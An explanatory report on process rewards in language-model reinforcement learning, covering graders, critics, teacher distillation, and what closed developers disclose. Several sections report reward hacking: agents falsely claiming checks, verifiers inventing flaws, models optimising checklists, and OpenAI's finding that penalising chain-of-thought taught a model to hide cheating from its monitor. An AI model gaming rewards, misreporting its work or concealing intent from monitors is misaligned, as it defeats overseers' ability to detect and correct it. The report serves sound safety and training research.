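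They also claim that the model learns which tool calls were relevant. Their sample attempt shows how indirectly this happens. The agent had to compare numbers of billing complaints, find when a particular employee last logged in, and calculate how often customers left feedback. It made the right kinds of lookup to find the employee, but started from the wrong complaint. For the feedback, it used a financial markets tool, searched for a company name twice, and finally requested a share-price history. If this attempt scored above its group's average, GRPO would reinforce those five useless calls as strongly as the relevant lookups. The model would learn to avoid them only through comparison across many attempts.

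The dataset is better evidence about industry practice than the benchmark scores are. Scale advertises rubrics that supply "both process and outcome rewards" and invites interested readers to get in touch, so at least one supplier expects developers to want step-level criteria. The article names no buyers, and Scale has an interest in reporting that its data works. The article shows that such data is for sale, but not whether any released model was trained on it.

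### Ways to game a grader

A policy can exploit a grader much as it can exploit a PRM, since both are learned models. For example, an agent could claim to have checked a figure against two sources when it had opened only one. A grader that sees only the answer may believe the claim, but one that sees the tool calls can look for the second source.

Moonshot faced a version of this problem on tasks that require K2 to follow detailed instructions. A program checks requirements such as length, and a grader checks those that need more judgement. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

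Comparing claims with the trajectory is not enough if the grader lacks the facts. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an academic study, tested graders on pairs of long answers, one written with a reference document and the other without. Random choice would be right half the time. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% across encyclopaedic, scientific and medical questions without tools, and 62.8% with tools for looking up evidence. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained to use such tools reached 91.3%, partly because its training pairs were made in the same way as the test pairs. On two established benchmarks made by others, it averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of an existing grader at 78.1%.

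Their reward for the grader gives credit for choosing the right tools only if the final verdict is also correct, so the grader can't earn anything by making sensible searches and then ignoring the results. Agents-A1 does the reverse and gives process credit only to failed attempts.

Partial credit for a single item can also be a weakness. StepFun's judges originally marked items as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, but StepFun found that strong models agreed less with each other and with human experts about the "partly satisfied" category. It therefore gives no credit for a desirable item unless the report satisfies it fully, and counts an undesirable item in full even if it is only partly present. Under the original marks, a report that half-addressed four desirable items would have earned as much as one that fully addressed two. Under the stricter rule, the first report earns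 nothing, which removes the incentive to touch on everything superficially.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier itself could cheat. DeepSeek trained it to match scores from mathematicians, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in the verifier's analysis exist and justify its score. The verifier's reward became

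reward = format × closeness to the expert's score × quality of the analysis

If the analysis is worthless, the last factor is zero and a correct score earns no reward. After this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier produced both the reward and those quality ratings, so part of the increase may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier. Human experts graded the final model's best competition proofs and credited it with solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those proofs came from an extensive search that generated and refined many proofs for each problem.

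DeepSeek also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work accurately. The model writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. If a proof deserves 0, the model earns nothing for rating it perfect and 0.24 for correctly identifying its flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model still earns more for a correct proof than for an accurate assessment of a bad one.

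This safeguard responds to a problem relevant to any model that grades itself. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both use the policy as the grader, but it grades finished work in a separate step. Moonshot continually updates K2's critic on tasks with checkable answers so that its grading keeps pace with the policy. Moonshot relies on these updates also improving the critic's grading of creative writing, which has no checkable answers.

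Even accurate verdicts can reward the wrong thing if some items are much easier to satisfy than others. NVIDIA warns that too many intermediate rewards can teach a model "to optimize the checklist instead of the task", and advises developers to compare the scores of 50 to 100 outputs with their own judgement before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, illustrates the difference between the two with rule-based penalties for faults in tool calls. During training, one office-work agent's reward, with penalties deducted, rose by 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%. Its task score rose by only 11.0 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the increase in reward therefore came from avoiding penalties, which the combined reward alone would not have shown.

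Moonshot dealt with this in a later model, Kimi K2.5, by phasing out the secondary rewards during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the coordinating agent initially earned extra reward for genuine time savings from parallel work and for making sure its helpers finished, but Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of both rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for task performance. A developer could treat the step items in a rubric the same way, using them to guide early attempts and dropping them before the policy learns to exploit them. *AgentOmnia* (2026) instead reports analysing trajectories throughout training for signs of reward hacking and revising the rewards based on the findings.

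Showing the grader more of the trajectory makes it harder for an agent to lie about its actions, but the benefit depends on what the grader is shown. The surrounding software records tool calls, so an agent can't easily fake having opened a page. The policy can write anything in its chain of thought, so grading that text may only teach the policy to sound careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated showing the chain of thought to their graders as a mistake. A developer that wants to reward good research habits can avoid much of this risk by showing the grader the tool calls and their results but not the chain of thought.

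## Token-level signals from critics and teacher models

The critic in PPO and the teacher in on-policy distillation can also give each token its own credit, without a PRM, a rule or a grader. Critics are now fairly rare in published pipelines, but distillation has become common. Whether process rewards are already standard therefore depends heavily on whether a teacher's signal counts as one.

### How a critic divides one score

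The critic's prediction V(s_t) is the reward it expects, given everything written before token t. The basic unit of credit is the change in that prediction:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

With an outcome reward, r_t is zero until the last token, where the actual result replaces the prediction. PPO usually combines these changes through generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. Leaving out the discount factor, the formula is

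A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later events affect the credit for earlier tokens. The table applies λ = 0 and λ = 1 to the failed attempt at the primes below 20. It uses invented predictions and treats each step as one token.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
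| Lists the primes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Adds correctly as far as 41 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Writes that 41 plus 17 is 57 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Answers 76 | 0.1 | 0 (actual reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GRPO gave all of these steps −1. At λ = 0, the slip gets nearly all the negative credit and the correct additions get positive credit, but any error in the critic's predictions becomes an error in the credit. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so each step's credit is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. This is less sensitive to the critic's errors, but the correct list again gets some negative credit because of later steps. That negative credit averages out over many attempts, so the drawback of a high λ is noise.

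### Dropping or keeping the critic

A critic adds to the memory PPO needs. Lambert counts it as the fourth model, after the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy, and it is usually another large language model that has to be updated throughout training. GRPO drops the critic, which saves that memory but means tokens no longer get separate credit.

Critics are also hard to train on long reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of work that followed R1, describes a method, VC-PPO, that addresses two faults, one of which comes from initialising the critic with a reward model. According to *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reasoning in multimodal models, a reward model tends to score early tokens too low, so those tokens get inflated advantages at the start of training. VC-PPO corrects this by training the critic on actual results before the policy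 changes.

The other fault comes from λ, which is commonly set to 0.95. At that setting, the weight on an event 100 tokens later is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the final reward has very little effect on the training signal at the start of a long chain of thought. VC-PPO trains the critic with λ = 1, so that the final reward informs every prediction, and keeps 0.95 for the policy to limit noise.

ByteDance built on these fixes in *VAPO* (2025). The full method brought Qwen-32B to 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO. The score was 11% without the critic's preliminary training and 33% without the separate values of λ. Four of VAPO's seven changes concern other parts of training, so the 55-point gain doesn't measure what a critic adds. The experiment does show that a poor critic can make PPO fail badly, which may be one reason developers found GRPO attractive.

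It is less certain how much ByteDance relied on a critic for its released Seed models. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, cites the critic-based methods VAPO and VC-PPO but also DAPO, which is critic-free, so ByteDance could have used either approach or both.

StepFun is a clearer case. It trained Step-DeepResearch, its report-writing agent, with PPO because it expected a critic to detect harmful patterns, such as repetitive loops, that one score for the whole report would not pinpoint. StepFun set λ to 1, so the critic supplies a separate baseline for each token, as in the last column of the table.

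Critics may be regaining some popularity. *S3AC* (2026), which proposes a critic-based method, cites two 2026 projects, SAO and CompactionRL, that apply PPO to large models with one attempt per task. With a single attempt, there is no group from which to compute a baseline, so a critic is a natural substitute. But Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA all describe using GRPO in the 2025 and 2026 pipelines discussed below.

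Even a working critic can assign credit inaccurately. *TPPO* (2026) tests whether, between two points in a solution, a critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the success rate of sampled completions. Redesigning the critic so its prediction accumulates from token to token improved agreement by only 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Scoring each token against a teacher

In on-policy distillation, the policy (often called the student) writes its own answer, and a teacher model then reads the same text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The usual advantage is

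A_t = ln(teacher's probability of the token / policy's probability of the token)

Suppose the policy has written "41 plus 17 is". The teacher gives 58 a probability of 0.6 as the next token, and the policy gives it 0.3. If the policy writes 58, the advantage is ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69. The teacher gives 57 a probability of 0.01, and the policy gives it 0.2, so if the policy writes 57, the advantage is ln(0.01/0.2), or −3.0. Training makes 58 more likely and 57 much less likely, without checking the sum.

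The teacher scores each token in the context the policy produced. If the policy mistakenly writes 57 and then says that 57 plus 19 is 76, the teacher may well assign 76 a high probability, because it follows from the text so far. The penalty then falls mostly on the 57. In ordinary distillation, the policy imitates answers written by the teacher. This gives it little practice at continuing after such mistakes, because a good teacher would rarely make them.

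This method needs neither a group of attempts nor a final reward. Its weakness is that the score depends on which token the policy happened to draw. In the example, the policy has a probability of 0.5 left for all other tokens and the teacher has 0.39. If these count as a single alternative, its advantage is ln(0.39/0.5), or −0.25. The same position can therefore produce +0.69, −3.0 or −0.25, with an average of

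0.3 × 0.69 + 0.2 × (−3.0) + 0.5 × (−0.25) ≈ −0.52

The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the teacher's. A developer can calculate it over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from one token, which removes this source of noise but requires far more data from the teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026), on an engineering model with four specialist teachers, describes a compromise that keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category. This method measures the divergence in the opposite direction, however.

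The signal is dense because every token gets a number, but some numbers affect training more than others. In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the size of an update depends on the gap between the two models and on how unlikely the token was under the policy. By their formula, the update for 57 in this example is about five times as large as the update for 58, and a token that both models assign a probability close to 1 has hardly any effect. In their mathematics runs, tokens that were unlikely under the policy accounted for a disproportionate share of the training signal.

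### Distillation in released models

Alibaba used on-policy distillation to train the six smaller models in its Qwen3 family, with the two largest as teachers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the 17,920 that reinforcement learning took to reach 67.6%. This saving depends on already having a strong teacher, which Alibaba had to produce with reinforcement learning. In 170 training steps, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

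In Qwen3, distillation was mainly a way to make small models cheaply. Developers have since applied it to their largest models, using it to combine specialists that would otherwise be hard to train together. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem as a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes another worse. Xiaomi trained separate teachers, many of them with reinforcement learning, then had a student with 309 billion parameters learn from whichever teacher matched each task. By default, it also added an outcome term:

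A_t = ln(teacher's probability / policy's probability) + α · outcome advantage

Xiaomi's results are good but uneven. The table gives a selection of its benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
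| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student outscored the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, usually by less than a point. Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but on web research the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points available, and its creative writing got worse. Because the outcome term was on by default, readers cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the teachers.

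*GLM-5* (2026) explains that training a model on one objective after another can erode skills it learned earlier. To recover those skills, Zhipu AI used distillation in the final stage, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and the log ratio in place of the GRPO advantage. It needed only one attempt per prompt because it no longer had to calculate a group average.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation from more than ten specialist models "entirely replaced" the stage in which the previous model had learned many kinds of task through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still trained each specialist with GRPO. During distillation, it calculated the divergence between student and teacher over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because it found that the noise in the single-token estimate often destabilised training. Storing every probability from every teacher would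 have taken too much space, so DeepSeek saved the teachers' final internal states and reconstructed the probabilities when needed.

NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and ran distillation twice, training some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student. It generated 16 attempts per prompt in the preceding reinforcement learning stage, but only one for distillation, after finding that more brought no additional benefit there.

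NVIDIA had more trouble with a later model, Nemotron 3.5 Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some of Super's benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell. NVIDIA split training into two stages and put the skills most likely to decline in the first. It did not use this kind of distillation for the smaller Lightning model.

| Released model | Teachers | Part of the teacher's distribution used | Outcome reward in the same stage |
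|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, six smaller models | The two largest Qwen3 models | Output distribution | None described |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Domain specialists | Sampled token | Yes, by default |
| GLM-5 | Earlier checkpoints | Sampled token | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Full vocabulary | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists | Sampled token | No |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Full vocabulary | No |

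The last row comes from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean developer Upstage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also places Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in this group. Xiaomi appears to have used its approach again in a later model, since *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes MiMo-V2.5 as combining teacher and outcome advantages. These examples all come from developers who publish their methods, so they cannot show how common distillation is at companies that do not.

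### The case for calling this process supervision

Distillation is much closer to standard practice than PRMs are. Several major developers use it to update the policy when training released models, rather than only to filter data or rank answers. In most of the rows above, it provides the whole training signal for its stage. A token to which the teacher assigns low probability gets a negative advantage even if the final answer is correct. People usually want this kind of fine-grained correction from a process reward.

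There is also a mathematical reason to think that a teacher's probabilities contain information about useful steps. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model that has finished reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from. If training maximised reward while penalising departures from the reference, and reached the best possible policy, then

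optimal advantage = β · ln(trained model's probability / reference model's probability)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the teacher is the trained model and the student is still the reference, the log ratio in distillation is this advantage divided by β. With β = 0.1, the scores of +0.69 and −3.0 would mean that writing 58 is worth about 0.07 more than the policy's average choice, and that writing 57 is worth about 0.3 less. The teacher would then be passing on what it had learned about which steps lead to reward.

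*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, documents a run that comes close to this arrangement. The teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained for five steps of reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and the task reward during distillation was zero. But five steps are unlikely to produce an optimal policy, and production pipelines are usually further from the theory. For example, Zhipu's teachers came before its student, and Xiaomi's best teacher for web research had learned by imitation. Oh and colleagues warn that if the two models differ too much, general differences in how they write will dominate the ratio. They tested the ratio for scoring finished trajectories and locating errors, not as a reward.

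### Prediction, resemblance and correctness

The main objection to counting critics as process rewards is that they learn only from final rewards and so add no new judgement of the steps. In the primes example, the advantages at λ = 0 add up to −0.5, the actual reward minus the critic's initial prediction. Different intermediate predictions would shift credit between steps without changing that total. A process reward, by contrast, can give one correct attempt a higher total reward than another because its steps were better.

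In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026), working at Meta, trained reward models to predict the final score at every token, without step labels. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 in place of 8, the predicted score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers came out right. He warns that the output measures the expected result, "not intrinsic prefix quality". On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error, his 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics averaged 44.9, while a PRM trained on step labels averaged 78.3. That PRM had 72 billion parameters, so the labels probably explain only part of the gap.

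This objection would also exclude some models that researchers call PRMs. A PRM trained on success probabilities gets its labels from final answers and estimates much the same thing as a critic. The better distinction is how training uses the estimate. Adding a PRM's score to the reward can change which behaviour earns the most, whereas a critic is meant to help the policy learn from a reward that stays the same. A critic is therefore better described as a method of credit assignment than as a process reward. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) could make this boundary less clear. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before predicting a value, which may involve examining individual steps much as a grader does, although the critic's predictions are still trained against actual results.

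Teacher models raise a different problem. They do bring in outside information, but they reward resemblance, so a correct step can score badly if the teacher would have put it differently. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the token reward as a measure of how strongly the teacher prefers the student's token, which does not directly measure whether the step is valid. If the teacher confidently makes a mistake, training will teach the policy to make it too.

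An experiment in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this objection. As a student trained on rubric scores became more accurate, the teacher's probability for its answers fell. The teacher also assigned lower probability to the student's correct answers than to its incorrect ones. If the teacher's probabilities measured correctness, they should have risen with the student's accuracy.

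A student's resemblance to its teacher is most informative when the teacher shares the student's origins and has learned to do the task better. Most of these developers try to arrange this, so their teachers' signals convey more than style, but they still don't verify correctness. Dense token-level supervision appears to have become common, and perhaps standard, among developers who publish detailed reports, while direct rewards for correct steps have not.

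In distillation, process rewards can also influence a student through its teachers' training. NVIDIA trained its software engineering teacher mainly on whether hidden tests passed, but also gave negative advantages to tokens in malformed reasoning and tool calls. DeepSeek trained its specialists with different length penalties to produce different amounts of reasoning. The students then learned from these teachers' probabilities without receiving either penalty directly. Because the teacher scores the chain of thought along with the rest of the output, a student can acquire reasoning habits that the teacher was rewarded for, even if no grader reads the student's reasoning.

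## What closed developers disclose about their rewards

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models without publishing the weights, and they reveal much less about training than the developers discussed so far. Their most specific disclosures about rewards concern whether graders should read the chain of thought, and several occasions when graders read it by accident. The reports of these accidents also confirm that part of the reward in production comes from language models that read transcripts.

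### Training descriptions and monitoring scores

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safety tests. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI states that its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". That phrase would be accurate whether the reward came from a check of the answer, a process reward model (PRM) or a grader that read every step.

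The same card describes deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about OpenAI's safety policies before it responds to a potentially unsafe request. A developer could teach this by having the model imitate examples or by rewarding the model for doing it, and the card's description fits either method.

OpenAI's cards also include monitorability scores, which measure how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it observes, such as the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI later added these scores to the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. A high score for the finished model suggests that training did not badly distort its reasoning, but several kinds of reward could lead to the same score.

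### Why OpenAI advises against grading reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* that it had used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini during training on coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because the model's reasoning often included an explicit intention to cheat. Two of the exploits found this way had affected nearly all of the training environments, and the rate of cheating fell after OpenAI's staff fixed the bugs that made them possible.

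OpenAI then tested lowering the agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. This penalty is a process reward from a grader. The agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an agent trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can reduce cheating but make the reasoning worse evidence of whether the model cheated. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model cheats on 10% of tasks and its reasoning reveals this in 90% of those cases. About 1% of the attempts with no cheating revealed in the reasoning then involve cheating. After training against the monitor, the model cheats on only 5% of tasks, but its reasoning reveals this in only 10% of those cases. Cheating now occurs in about 4.5% of the attempts where the reasoning reveals none.

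The penalty can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has stopped mentioning it, so training reinforces both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for monitoring models' reasoning, notes that reasoning that training doesn't directly reward or penalize may contain information the reward discourages the model from showing in its output, including an intention to misbehave.

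OpenAI recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the chain of thought. It acknowledged that light pressure could make models more capable and better aligned, but warned that it would be hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. OpenAI was thus accepting some loss of performance to keep the reasoning useful as evidence of those intentions. DeepSeek had a different objection, that step scores were unreliable and not worth the computation.

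In this experiment, the monitor that affected the reward was given only the chain of thought, and OpenAI notes that the hidden cheating was possible only because of this. The result is evidence against rewarding what a model writes in its reasoning, but not against process rewards in general, because it doesn't show what would happen if a grader penalised the actions themselves.

### Reasoning as a private space

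By December 2025, OpenAI was describing the policy of not punishing the chain of thought as a feature of how reasoning models learn. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says the chain of thought gives the model "a private space where it can think whatever it wants" without punishment. OpenAI says training searches for the reasoning most useful in reaching a "high reward final answer".

That nearly describes an outcome reward, but OpenAI offers it as a general explanation of reasoning models and does not tie it to the training of a particular model. The explanation also omits what happens between the reasoning and the answer when an agent makes dozens of tool calls.

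Training can still shape reasoning that no grader reads. OpenAI mentions that limits on time or tokens give a model an incentive to reason less. A model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-reward answers. OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline in monitorability, but cautions that this is a small sample and that larger runs might have a different effect.

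Some researchers question whether rewards on reasoning must always make it less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output. Mutual information is the average of

ln(probability of the output given the reasoning / probability of the output without it)

If an answer has a probability of 0.2 on its own and 0.8 once the reasoning is known, the term is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning has no bearing on the answer, the term is zero. The reward uses no monitor, so it does not train the policy to win a monitor's approval. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and report improvements in all three. This research result suggests that the case against grading reasoning depends on what the reward measures, though it is not evidence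 of production practice.

### What the 2026 guidelines rule out

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

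Hiding the reasoning from the grader is stricter than the March 2025 advice, which was to limit how strongly the reward depends on the reasoning. It is also a more reliable safeguard than telling the grader to ignore the reasoning.

The guidelines describe what developers should do, and OpenAI called rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This makes it more likely that OpenAI follows the guideline on graders, but it doesn't establish that any particular model was trained under it.

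According to The Indian Express, the same guidelines recommend that developers tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit their training environments. Such a reward may depend on the model's actions. Suppose two agents submit programs that pass their tests, but the second agent had opened a file containing the answers. A grader that checks only the program gives both a reward of 1, while one that also reads the tool calls can give the second agent 0 without seeing its reasoning.

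Some exploits, such as a deleted test, are visible in the finished work, and a grader that checks only for these would still give an outcome reward. But it would have to read the steps to penalise the agent that opened the answers. The guideline therefore allows process rewards on actions and gives developers a reason to use them.

The table applies the guideline to the kinds of signal that developers might use.

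| Signal | What it uses from the chain of thought | Status under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that scores the reasoning | All of it | Ruled out |
| PRM that scores each line of reasoning | All of it | Ruled out if a PRM counts as an automated grader |
| Grader that reads tool calls and their results | Nothing | Allowed |
| Program that penalises malformed calls | Nothing | Allowed |
| Penalty on the length of the reasoning | The number of tokens | Unclear |
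| Critic or distillation teacher | Every token | Unclear |

The unclear cases matter because a distillation teacher can influence reasoning in finer detail than most graders do, even though it does not score the trajectory. Whether OpenAI would call such a teacher a grader is a question of terminology, but the answer has large practical consequences.

DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 scored the reasoning along with the answer, which would violate OpenAI's guideline. MiniMax's reward for well-structured reasoning would also violate it if a grader supplies that reward.

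### Monitors that read the reasoning

A language model can read the chain of thought during training without acting as a grader. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check tool calls, available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour.

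The monitors' verdicts go to people, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the responsible teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

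A grader's score enters the reward, while an alert from this system leads to an investigation. Reports that OpenAI's systems read reasoning during training are therefore not evidence that the company rewards reasoning. The distinction would be less clear if a developer discarded every flagged trajectory before the update, because selecting which attempts a model learns from is also a way of rewarding it.

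### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded chains of thought by mistake. At Anthropic, the error exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At OpenAI, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reports these figures in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), its assessment of OpenAI's own account.

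The percentages aren't directly comparable. Redwood notes that OpenAI's account refers to a "portion of training", so the 1.5% may be a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one part. Neither figure measures how much the chain of thought affected the scores, since a grader might see it and ignore it.

Redwood had already criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood explained that preserving the ability to monitor the chain of thought was not a top priority because Anthropic's risk report relied little on it. Redwood did not consider the errors representative of Anthropic's safety work. It also praised OpenAI for apparently preventing training against the chain of thought.

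OpenAI then found its own lapses when it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past runs. The company had publicly advised against grading reasoning and had staff working to prevent it, but it did not notice the lapses at the time. A stated policy is good evidence of what a developer intends, but only an audit of the training runs can establish what information the graders received.

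### Redwood's judgement of the evidence

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

The first part of that evidence is OpenAI's comparison of graders. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two versions of the second grader, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. This rules out a large effect of the reasoning on the grades. But if changing the prompt alone causes disagreement 3% of the time, the comparison couldn't detect an extra 1% caused by the reasoning.

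OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A small effect on the reward can still matter if training is long enough. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader was used on 1.5% of them and the reasoning altered its verdict in 1% of those cases, the number of affected tokens would be

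0.015 × 0.01 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion

Redwood thinks it plausible that even this small fraction is more reinforcement learning than was used in almost all research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly.

OpenAI answered part of this objection with experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. It is less sure about rarer ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions goals its developers would not want. Redwood puts the chance that the accidental grading suppressed evidence of that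 kind at about 3%.

Redwood's assessment also depends on how much it trusts OpenAI. Redwood struggled to evaluate an early draft, and OpenAI responded by adding the most important missing information. Some claims still rest on evidence OpenAI has not shared. Redwood considers the account very reasonable if the gaps have innocent explanations, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes OpenAI reported selectively.

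It also warns against focusing too much on these errors. Rewards for outputs can change the reasoning indirectly, and OpenAI sometimes trains models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on any damage. Redwood considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### What the lapses reveal about production rewards

The existence of the graders is more relevant to how developers reward their models than the effect on monitorability is. According to Redwood, the graders' scores informed the reward, and OpenAI's mistake was including the chain of thought in the transcripts given to the graders. OpenAI intended to use a grader, and its use contributed to models that OpenAI released. The 1.5% figure covers only the affected grader, so it is not an estimate of how much of the training used graders of any kind.

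Redwood's review doesn't give the graders' instructions, so it is unclear what the graders were looking for. A transcript can include tool calls, their results and messages to the user, but a grader could read all of it just to judge whether the task was complete. Nothing in the review suggests that the graders scored individual steps separately.

| Disclosure | Source of the reward | Whether steps earn reward | Whether graders see the reasoning |
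|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 recommendation | Not stated for released models | Not stated | Advises against strong pressure on it |
| OpenAI, December 2025 explanation | "High reward final answer" | Not stated | Reasoning goes unpunished |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines, as reported | Graders, among others | Penalties for exploiting the environment | They should not |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking lapse | Graders, at least in part | Not stated | Yes, by accident |
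| Anthropic, Claude lapses, as Redwood reports them | Graders, at least in part | Not stated | Yes, by accident |

The table leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, so it does not show what is typical of closed developers. Meta's use of learned step scores to filter data for Llama 3 does not show this either, because Llama 3 is an older model family with published weights.

More information about OpenAI may come from outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

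Apollo will test the claim that "training did not incentivize subversion", meaning that the rewards did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Apollo could report its conclusion without revealing whether OpenAI scores individual steps. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which could well include the design of OpenAI's rewards, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

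## Whether closed developers use process rewards without saying so

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not said whether they reward individual steps when they train their main models. Many outsiders suspect that they do, for reasons that form an argument:

1. These companies did some of the earliest research on process supervision.
2. On long agent tasks, a reward at the end is a weak signal.
3. The companies have the money and staff to make judgements of steps reliable.
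4. They have commercial reasons to keep their training recipes secret.
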